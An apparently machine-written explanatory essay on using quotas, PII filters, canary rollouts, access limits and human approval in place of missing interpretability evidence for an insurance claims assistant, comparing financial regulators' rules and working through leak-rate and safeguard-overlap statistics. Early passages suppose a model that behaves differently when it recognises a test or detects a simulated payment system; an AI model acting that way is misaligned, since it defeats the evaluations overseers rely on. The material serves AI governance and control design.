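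After thalidomide, regulators demanded better trials, including tests for harm to the foetus, but they still approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, so the case doesn't refute the second premise. The provider can also look for unexpected failures in live traffic without writing a test for each one in advance. But somebody still has to recognise those failures, which is hard when, for example, a wrong deadline looks much like a right one.

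The comparison with medicine is also weaker because a drug contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, whereas a provider may replace its model every few weeks. Measurements of one version are only indirect evidence about the next, so the provider has to repeat them.

A more difficult objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Engineers had a similar problem with the Comet, the first jet airliner. In the 1950s, a section of its fuselage survived about 16,000 simulated flights, but two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, each after fewer than 1,300 flights. Investigators concluded that an earlier pressure test had strengthened the metal in the test section, so it lasted far longer than the aircraft in service. They needed to understand metal fatigue to explain the misleading result.

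A provider can measure an AI model's behaviour on real traffic, or on replayed conversations that are hard to tell from real ones. This works reasonably well for ordinary answers but less well for the most dangerous actions. For example, the provider can't let the model make real payments to the wrong people as a test, so it has to simulate the payment system, and a capable model may detect the simulation.

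Interpretability evidence can reveal signs that a model can detect when it is being tested, so a provider without this evidence also has less reason to trust the measurements meant to replace it.

### Rare but very large harms

To meet the third premise, the provider has to state how much harm is acceptable. The average harm on ordinary days can be misleading if a rare failure is much worse than the common ones.

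Suppose the assistant makes 20 ordinary mistakes a day that cost £50 each, for a total of £365,000 a year. Suppose also that one answer in a billion sends an insurer's whole customer file to a stranger, which costs £100 million. The assistant gives 73 million answers a year, so the chance of such a leak in a given year is about 7%, and the expected cost is £7.3 million. That is 20 times the cost of the ordinary mistakes, even though the provider will probably never see such a leak.

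Testing can't show that such a failure is rare enough. By the rule of three, the provider would need three billion answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion. That would take 41 years at the assistant's current traffic.

Aviation regulators similarly want a failure that would destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years without such a failure. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and analyse how those failures could combine. If two backup systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, provided that the failures are independent. To check that they are, engineers have to know whether the systems share a power supply or a hydraulic line. For the worst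 failures, then, engineering does depend on understanding how the system works.

Removing the model's ability to cause the largest harms is better than doing more testing. If the server lets the assistant read only one customer's records at a time and gives it no tool for sending files, the assistant can't send the whole customer file to anyone through these channels. If staff must approve every payment, a wrong calculation doesn't move money by itself. These restrictions reduce the worst possible harm from one answer, and the provider can check them by inspecting ordinary software.

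Outside controls have limits, because a single answer can still be catastrophic for one person, for example if the assistant gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Keeping disclosures to an average of one a week would not protect her. The provider could set a separate tolerance for addresses, or stop the assistant from disclosing them at all.

A single model can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. If a new law changes claims deadlines and 2% of questions are about them, the assistant could give 4,000 wrong answers on the first day across all fifty insurers. Fifty separate claims departments would probably not all misread the law in the same way.

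### From tolerable harm to permission

Even if all three premises hold, the provider can't conclude that it may use the model, because preventing harm may not have been the only reason for wanting to understand the model.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give several other reasons. Customers may need an explanation of a decision that affects them, supervisors need to hold firms accountable, and firms need to find discrimination that could otherwise go unnoticed. A rate limit doesn't help explain a decision. If the assistant tells a claimant that her policy doesn't cover a burst pipe, she needs to know which clause excludes it, even if the system gives few wrong answers overall. Similarly, the payment-card rules require a substitute control to meet the intent of the original requirement.

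A simpler system might also do the job. The assistant could look up a payment date with ordinary database software, which an auditor can check line by line. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under various conditions. They also cite a contrary view from Canada's financial supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. If the simpler system performs as well, there is little reason to choose a poorly understood model, even if the harm it could do is tolerable.

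Insurers manage claims handlers without understanding how their brains work. They train a new handler, check her early work and limit the payments she can approve alone. Defenders of outside controls can cite this practice, and it is a good reply to anyone who says that a complete explanation is always necessary. But a manager can ask the handler why she refused a claim and hold her responsible for the decision. A language model can give reasons too, but they may not match how it produced the answer. Managers also have long experience of the mistakes people tend to make, and two handlers seldom make all the same ones.

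The argument is therefore strongest for a system that does frequent, low-stakes work, can't take irreversible actions, and gives answers that people can check. It is weak for a system that decides claims or moves money by itself.

### How financial supervisors divide

Supervisors disagree about how much of this argument to accept. The table separates rules that let a firm substitute other controls from rules that require several safeguards together.

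| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Can other controls replace understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Banks' models, except generative and agentic AI | For a time, while validation is unfinished |
| Financial Stability Institute paper, September 2025 | Proposals for AI in financial firms | Yes, if the gap is limited and the model performs clearly better |
| United Arab Emirates standards, November 2022 | Financial firms' models, including those from third parties | No, for a third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand |
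| Singapore guidelines, October 2026 | All AI in financial institutions | Partly, if the risk stays within the firm's risk appetite |
| EU AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | No, it requires several safeguards together |

The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the guidance of 2011. Under the new guidance, a bank should validate a model before first using it, though circumstances such as an urgent business need may make this impossible. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned about them, and decide on appropriate controls, such as limiting the model's use and monitoring it more closely. These two controls are much like a quota and a canary rollout.

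This allows substitution only while validation is incomplete, which is different from using a model that nobody knows how to validate. But the guidance also accepts some lasting alternatives. A bank may find it more practical to judge whether a model's design is sound by using interpretability measures or comparing it with other models than by evaluating its theory. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, which works well for predicted loan defaults but is harder for advice in ordinary language.

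The provider of the insurance assistant could use the guidance only as an analogy, even if its customers were large US banks, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for those systems. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

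### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals

The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published a paper in which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names, point out an awkward feature of existing rules. Supervisors tell banks to examine risky models most closely, and a model counts as riskier if it is hard to explain. The rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

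One proposed starting point is for supervisors to require inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least explanation techniques that are informative enough. A complex model may need several such techniques. A supervisor could also vary the standard with the risk, so that a tool for internal searches needs less explanation than one that decides on loans.

Some useful models would still fail the standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a supervisor waive part of it on these conditions:

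- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler, more traditional ones.
- The gap in explainability is limited, taking into account how risky the use is.
- The firm applies enough safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, continuous monitoring, better control of data, and human oversight.
- For uses that could seriously affect consumers or the firm's soundness, the firm is ready to stop using the model quickly if it finds a relevant flaw.

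They also propose circuit breakers, which automatically halt a model in extreme or unexpected situations. For example, the insurance provider could shut down the assistant if staff corrected it five times as often as usual. But a circuit breaker acts only after something triggers it, so it doesn't prevent the first harmful answer.

This is a form of substitution, since the safeguards are meant to "compensate for insufficient explainability". But the insurance assistant would probably not qualify. The provider's report does not cover how the model repeats customers' records, and this is not a limited gap in a system that reads them all day. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that firms do not know how the large language models they buy were trained, and that poor explainability may restrict such models to low-risk activities.

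For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests a different limit. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-adjusted assets. If it uses its own models to calculate that total, the result can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. For example, if the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's model gives £50 billion, the bank must use £72.5 billion. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could set a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allow them only for certain types of risk.

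A floor limits how far the model can understate the risk, even if nobody explains the mistake. Written advice has no similar limit, because nobody can set a minimum score for the accuracy of an answer about policy cover. However, the provider could have the server reject any payment figure that differs by more than 10% from the result of a simple formula.

The paper also summarises guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Explanations are especially important when AI influences decisions on claims. If a very complex system can't be explained as well as desired, the insurer should consider guardrails and human oversight, and document them. But if the risks are high or the explanation tools are limited, it could consider a simpler model. When the system can't give enough confidence under new conditions, it should fail safely or pass the case to a person. For example,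 the assistant could send every question about a newly changed deadline to a claims handler.

### The United Arab Emirates and Singapore

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes the strictest position. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under its rule, a firm that doesn't fully understand a third-party model can't make it fit for purpose by adding a filter or a quota.

The rule gives firms a strong reason to demand information from suppliers, and it stops them from blaming a supplier for a model they never examined. But taken literally, it would rule out every commercial language model, because even the suppliers don't fully understand them. A supervisor might accept a less demanding reading, under which the firm must understand the model's purpose, data and limitations, though this would leave the word "fully" with very little meaning.

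Singapore's rules are more flexible. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They cover all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report, describes a rule close to the provider's argument. Under the rule, a financial institution should obtain sufficient assurance from its AI supplier and assess whether the system suits the intended use. If it faces practical limits or the assurance is insufficient, it should adopt compensating controls. An insurer that can't inspect the assistant's activations could therefore compensate with other safeguards.

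The institution is still accountable for the service. If it can't reduce the risk to the level it has decided to accept (its risk appetite), it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the supplier's system. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) adds that an institution should look at transparency, explainability and plans for unexpected behaviour before deciding to use such a system.

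The required effort depends on the use. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering clients' information, is enough for proofreading emails. Insurance underwriting needs stricter examination and stronger controls because mistakes can seriously affect customers. The claims assistant would fall between the two, and closer to underwriting if claimants rely on its answers about deadlines.

According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), financial institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and the rest by 7 October 2028. The later group includes the rule on compensating controls, along with expectations on explainability, fairness, human oversight and testing, so an insurer can't treat a compensating control as an exemption from all of these. MAS plans to consult the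 industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

International standards may not settle the disagreement soon. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published 12 non-binding practices for adopting AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *From Principles To Practice* (2026) nevertheless describes regulators as moving in a common direction, with more emphasis on evidence that controls work. That emphasis makes measured results more valuable to a provider, whether or not a supervisor accepts them in place of an explanation.

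### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law rather than supervisory guidance. It applies its strictest product requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these include AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that only answers questions about car and home claims would probably fall outside that category, although a mistake could still do serious harm. If an insurer also used the assistant to price health policies, the high-risk rules would apply.

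Four articles are especially relevant:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, test against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks.
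- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must withstand errors and attacks, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as pricing health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

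Under Article 9, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, use other measures against the risks it can't eliminate. Outside controls such as a PII filter or quota fit this second step. A provider that gave the model unrestricted access to every customer's records and relied on a filter to catch the leaks would have trouble showing that it had taken the first step.

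A provider that meets Article 9 must still meet the other three. Even with a nearly perfect filter, the provider would have to give insurers enough information to interpret the answers and their staff a way to override them. A canary rollout can supply evidence of accuracy for Article 15, but not the transparency that Article 13 requires.

None of the four articles requires a full account of the model's internal calculations, so an incomplete interpretability report is not automatically a breach. The provider may be able to meet Article 13 with good instructions, measured error rates and references to the policy clauses behind each answer. If insurers still couldn't tell when to trust the assistant, a stricter quota would reduce the number of answers they misjudged, but the provider would still be in breach.

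## Choosing and setting the controls

A provider that wants quotas, a filter and canary rollouts to stand in for missing interpretability evidence has to decide which harm each one is for and how strict to make it. It can do this in seven steps:

1. Write down the claim that the missing evidence would have supported.
2. Name the gap that prevents the provider from making that claim.
3. List the harms that the gap leaves open.
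4. Match each harm to a control that bounds it, or conclude that none does.
5. Set the numbers from a tolerance, which is the amount of harm the company has agreed to accept.
6. Test the controls, first separately and then together.
7. Give each control an owner, an expiry date, and conditions for relaxing it or stopping the service.

### The claim, the gap and the harms

The claim should be specific enough to be proved false. For the insurance assistant, the provider could claim that no more than 1 answer in 40,000 discloses personal data to somebody who isn't entitled to it, in any language the insurers use. At 200,000 answers a day, that allows 5 wrongful disclosures a day, or about one per insurer every ten days.

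The provider can't make this claim because of the coverage gap in its interpretability report. More research could close that gap, and the provider could then relax the controls. But insurers that can't inspect the model at all have an access gap, and should expect to need the controls for as long as they use the model.

Published catalogues can help the provider list possible harms. The *AI Governance Framework* (2026) from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes 11 operational risks with financial examples, such as a loan summary that includes a bankruptcy the applicant never had. The provider should keep only the harms that the missing evidence would have helped to rule out. For example, the catalogue includes an outage at the model's supplier, which needs ordinary planning rather than a compensating control because no analysis of the model would have prevented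 it.

### Matching harms to controls

The table assumes that the insurers may later let the assistant make payments. It includes model copying because providers often cite rate limits as a defence against it. However, interpretability evidence would do little to prevent copying, so a rate limit set for that purpose doesn't compensate for the missing evidence.

| Harm | Quota or rate limit | PII filter | Canary rollout |
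|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated small error, such as a wrong deadline | Partly: it caps the number of wrong answers, but only above normal use | No: the answer contains no misplaced personal data | Yes, if the error is common and somebody marks the answers |
| Disclosure of records | Partly: it slows deliberate collection but allows the first leak | Partly: it catches most numbers and email addresses but misses descriptions | Partly: it can show that an update leaks more, if something other than the filter counts the leaks |
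| Model copying | Partly: it raises the cost for each account, but a copier can open more | No: useful answers need not contain personal data | No: a copier can learn from either version |
| Rare severe output | No: one answer does the damage | Only if the harm lies in an identifier that the filter recognises | No: the output is too rare to appear in a small share of traffic |
| Irreversible action | Partly: it caps the total loss but not the first one | No: a payment to the wrong person may involve only permitted data | Hardly: a rollback restores the old version but not the money |

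Google's *Controls*, a catalogue that pairs safeguards with risks, recommends output checks against several of these harms, including disclosure and harmful actions by agents. It has no separate entries for rate limits or canary rollouts. A provider can use such a catalogue to identify controls relevant to a risk, but not to estimate how much of the risk will remain.

The textbook draft *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) estimates what would get past the controls on an assistant at an Indian insurer. It assumes that the model refuses 60% of users' attempts to override its instructions, a check on the question stops 70% of the rest, and a check on the answer stops half of what is left, so 6% get through. But these three controls stop no requests for files that the user isn't allowed to see. Only an access rule on the files reduces the share of those requests that get through,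 from 100% to 2%. The checks on questions and answers also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate that extra layers don't help against a harm that none of them can detect.

### When none of the three is enough

For rare but severe outputs and irreversible actions, the provider can first limit the harm one mistake can do. Google advises giving an agent only the tools and permissions its task requires and adjusting them for each request. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes permission checks before and after each tool call. If the assistant made payments, the server could let it pay only the bank account already on the claim, with limits of £500 per payment and 20 payments a day for each insurer. An insurer would then lose at most £10,000 a day, even if every payment were wrong.

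Larger payments need human approval, which Google recommends for any agent action that changes a user's data or acts on the user's behalf. Reviewing 300 payments a day at three minutes each would take staff 15 hours. To check that reviewers stay attentive, the insurer could mix in deliberately wrong payments, which the server would never execute, and measure how many the reviewers catch.

If neither measure brings the harm within tolerance, the assistant shouldn't do that part of the work. For example, if 1% of the questions concern people whose address must stay secret from a violent former partner, the insurers can block the assistant from opening those files and have staff answer those 2,000 questions a day. An insurer that doesn't know which customers need this protection should stop the assistant from giving out any address.

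### Setting the numbers from a tolerance

In the earlier example, 1,000 of the 200,000 daily answers wrongly disclosed personal data, and a filter with 95% recall let 50 of them through. That is ten times the tolerance of 5. The number depends on three quantities:

**escaped disclosures = answers × disclosure rate × (1 − recall)**

**50 = 200,000 × 0.005 × 0.05**

If only recall changes, it has to reach 1 − 5 ÷ 1,000 = 99.5%. If only the traffic changes, the assistant can give at most 5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.05) = 20,000 answers a day, or 10% of the total.

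| | Raise recall to 99.5% | Hold traffic at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped disclosures a day | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that an answer leaks data | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Questions left for staff | Those the filter wrongly blocks | 180,000 a day |
| Takes effect | Once the provider has found and tested a better filter | Immediately |

A rise of 4.5 percentage points would require the filter to catch nine out of ten of the disclosures it now misses. A larger detector may not be enough. When Hsu and Berlin more than doubled the size of their detector's underlying model, average recall rose by less than one point. The provider could instead lower the filter's threshold. If this raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 5%, the filter would flag 9,950 harmless answers a day (about 200 at each insurer) instead of 1,990.

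The provider also has to prove the improvement. By the rule of three, the filter must catch all of about 600 known disclosures for the provider to be 95% confident that recall is at least 99.5%. If the filter missed 5 out of 1,000, recall could still be just under 99%, and 10 or 11 disclosures a day would escape. A filter tuned to a tolerance may also exceed it when leakage is measured differently. *ReCoPII* (2026) describes detectors with thresholds chosen to keep leakage within 1.5% on validation data. Against a different set of labels, the detectors leaked between 0.78% and 3.63%.

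Holding the assistant to 10% of traffic reduces every kind of disclosure, including kinds nobody has thought of. Employees would have to answer the remaining questions, though, and at three minutes each that would take 180 hours a day at each insurer, the work of about 23 full-time employees. A slow start adds little expense for an insurer that hasn't launched the assistant, because it still has these employees, but an insurer that has moved them to other work can't easily move them back.

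The traffic limit also doesn't reduce the chance that an individual claimant's answer will leak data. The provider claimed at most 1 wrongful disclosure in 40,000 answers, and a rate of 1 in 4,000 doesn't meet that claim even though the daily total is the same. The limit is therefore a good temporary measure, but the provider still has to improve the filter or reduce the number of disclosures the model makes.

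The provider should base the quota on the highest error rate that its tests can't rule out, not on its best guess. If staff mark 300 answers and find no serious error, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. An insurer that tolerates an average of 6 serious errors a day would then need a quota of 600 answers a day, far below its normal 4,000. After 3,000 answers without a serious error, the quota could rise to 6,000.

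A similar calculation gives the size of a canary:

**answers a day = tolerated harm ÷ (worst plausible rate × days to notice)**

Suppose that an update might leak data in 1% of its answers, that staff would need two days to notice, and that the provider tolerates 10 leaks during the trial. The canary should then give at most 500 answers a day, or 0.25% of the traffic. Staff could read all of them in a little over eight hours a day.

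### Safeguards that fail together

Adding a second filter may be an easier way to reach 99.5%, provided that the disclosures the first filter misses are no harder than others for the second to catch. Under that assumption, a second filter that catches 90% of disclosures would miss one in ten of the 50 that escape the first, leaving 5.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the two extremes of how much safeguards' failures can overlap. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one safeguard if they always failed in the same cases.

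*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured where some real safeguards fall between these extremes. The test used 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, 174 hand-written rules, and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
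| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent safeguards that would do equally well:

**equivalent safeguards = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)**

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two language models, the result is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second one added about a third of what an independent safeguard would have added. For the rules and the language model, the result is about 2. Choosing the second model from a different company hardly helped. Some actions were harder for every model to judge, and Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method.

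Human programmers have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. The paper also cites a newer study in which a majority vote among programs from five AI models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

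If a second language-model filter missed half of what the first one misses, as happened with Yang's pair, recall would rise only to 97.5%, and 25 disclosures a day would escape. It is better to pair a language model with a filter that works differently, such as an index of customers' numbers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that trained recognisers, rule-based tools and language models make different mistakes on unfamiliar text, and recommends combining them. For medical text, Maier et al. (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, recommend treating anything flagged by any of 13 detectors as private. They left out two large language models that were 10 to 100 times slower and didn't improve detection. Combining filters also adds to the false flags. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless answers could together flag nearly 4,000 a day.

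Controls that work differently can still fail together, and Yang's statistical tests did not establish independence even for the rules and the models. On another team's dataset, the failures of those pairs were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The rules also missed 53% of the actions in a field they weren't written for. Some shared weaknesses are easy to predict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which may defeat the checks on both the question and the answer.

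A safeguard can also improve without improving the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three language models had missed.

The same could happen if the insurance provider tightened access to records. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily disclosures come from the wrong customer's file, and 100 from notes in the right file that mention somebody else. An access rule that stopped 98% of the wrong-file disclosures would leave 118. At 95% recall, the filter would miss about 6 of those. But suppose the 50 disclosures the filter missed each day before the rule was added were 30 from wrong files and 20 from the notes, where names and medical details are harder to detect. The access rule would stop nearly all of the 30 but none of the 20, so about 21 a day would escape. The provider would discover the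 difference only by testing the access rule and the filter together.

The test also needs a clear definition of a catch. One of Yang's language models missed 1.4% of the actions if referrals to a person counted as catches, but 9.8% if they didn't. A referral protects a claimant only if somebody deals with it before the answer goes out. In the opinion article *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski suggest asking what happens when a guardrail fails. If the insurance filter crashes, the assistant should send no answer rather than an unfiltered one, and the provider can check this by switching the filter off in a test system.

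### A check that doesn't rely on the filter

If a canary uses the filter to count leaks, it leaves out the ones the filter misses, so a much worse update can pass. Suppose an update adds 1,000 disclosures a day at full traffic, all of them phone numbers spelled out in words, which the filter misses. The filter still counts 950, so the canary passes, and after the full release 1,050 disclosures a day reach someone, up from 50.

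The provider therefore needs a separate check. Each insurer's staff, who are already allowed to see its customers' records, could read a random sample of the answers that passed the filter and judge whether each recipient was entitled to the answer. The table shows what the provider can conclude with 95% confidence from a sample with no disclosures, given that 197,060 answers pass the filter each day.

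| Answers read | Highest leak rate still possible | Leaks a day at full traffic | Traffic that keeps leaks to 5 a day | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,970 | 0.25% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 591 | 0.8% | 17 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 197 | 2.5% | 50 hours |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 49 | 10% | 200 hours |
| 118,000 | 1 in 39,300 | 5 | 100% | 1,970 hours |

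If staff at each insurer read 20 answers a day, or 1,000 a day across all the insurers, they would need 12 days to justify 10% of the traffic and nearly four months to justify all of it. The count restarts with each new version of the model, so a provider that updated every six weeks could collect at most 42,000 answers per version, enough to justify about 36% of the traffic. To justify more, it would have to pay for more reading or update less often.

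The system also has to do better than the tolerance if the sample is likely to contain no disclosures. If 50 disclosures a day were escaping, 12,000 answers would contain about three. The average at 10% of traffic would be 5 a day, as calculated above, but the provider couldn't be confident that the true figure was no higher. If staff find one disclosure, the provider can still calculate an upper limit by replacing the 3 in the rule of three with 4.7, or with 6.3 if they find two.

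Readers also miss some disclosures. If they notice only 80%, reading 12,000 answers is equivalent to reading 9,600 without missing any. The provider can estimate the share they notice by mixing invented disclosures into the sample.

A second, targeted sample would find leaks faster. Suppose a language model marks 2% of the passed answers as suspicious, and these include 40 of the 50 missed disclosures. Reviewers would find about one disclosure a day by reading 100 of the suspicious answers daily, compared with about one every 39 days by reading 100 random answers daily. The random sample is still needed to estimate how many disclosures are in the other 98%, which the targeted sample leaves out.

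### Owners, expiry dates and stopping rules

Each control should have a named owner with the authority to tighten it or stop the service. Google's catalogue lists who can implement each safeguard. The company that builds a model and the company that uses it can both check outputs, but only the second can manage access to the application, limit an agent's permissions or require approval. In the insurance case, each insurer would own the rules on who may see which record, and the provider would own the filter, the quotas and the canaries.

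The yearly review that the PCI Security Standards Council requires for payment cards is too slow for a model that may change every few weeks. The insurers could let their approval expire after six months, or sooner if the system changes. FINOS warns that a model's behaviour can shift when its supplier alters the hidden instructions, hardware, numerical precision or default settings, perhaps without telling customers. The model version can also change without notice. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was the record of which model had replied. The insurers should record the version that answers each request.

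If the approval expires without new evidence, the traffic should return to 10% automatically. Otherwise a temporary arrangement can last for years because nobody gets round to ending it. The provider and the insurers could agree on these further conditions before the launch:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff find no disclosure in 118,000 sampled answers from one version | Remove the traffic limit |
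| Staff find three or more disclosures in a four-week period at full traffic | Return to 10% of traffic |
| Staff find ten disclosures in one day | Switch the assistant off |
| An unexpected version of the model answers | Limit it to 0.25% of traffic until staff have checked it |
| The assistant gives out a protected address | Stop it from reading addresses the same day |

The threshold of three disclosures is based on the tolerance. In four weeks, staff read 28,000 answers. If 5 disclosures a day escape, the sample contains 0.7 on average, and three or more appear only about 3.5% of the time. If 50 a day escape, the sample contains seven on average, and staff find at least three about 97% of the time. This assumes that staff recognise every disclosure they read. A sudden fault that leaked data in 1% of answers would put about ten disclosures in a single day's sample.

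New interpretability evidence could also justify relaxing a control, but only a control on the harm that the evidence concerns. If researchers showed how the model decides which parts of a record to repeat, and the finding held on real traffic, the provider might accept a smaller sample of answers. The provider would still need the quota, because the finding would not be evidence about wrong deadlines.

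For a stopping rule to work, the insurer must also be able to manage without the assistant. Answering 4,000 questions a day at three minutes each takes 200 hours, or 25 full-time employees. An insurer that no longer has those employees will find reasons to keep a faulty assistant running, so it should arrange for replacement staff before it lets the assistant's share of traffic rise above 10%.
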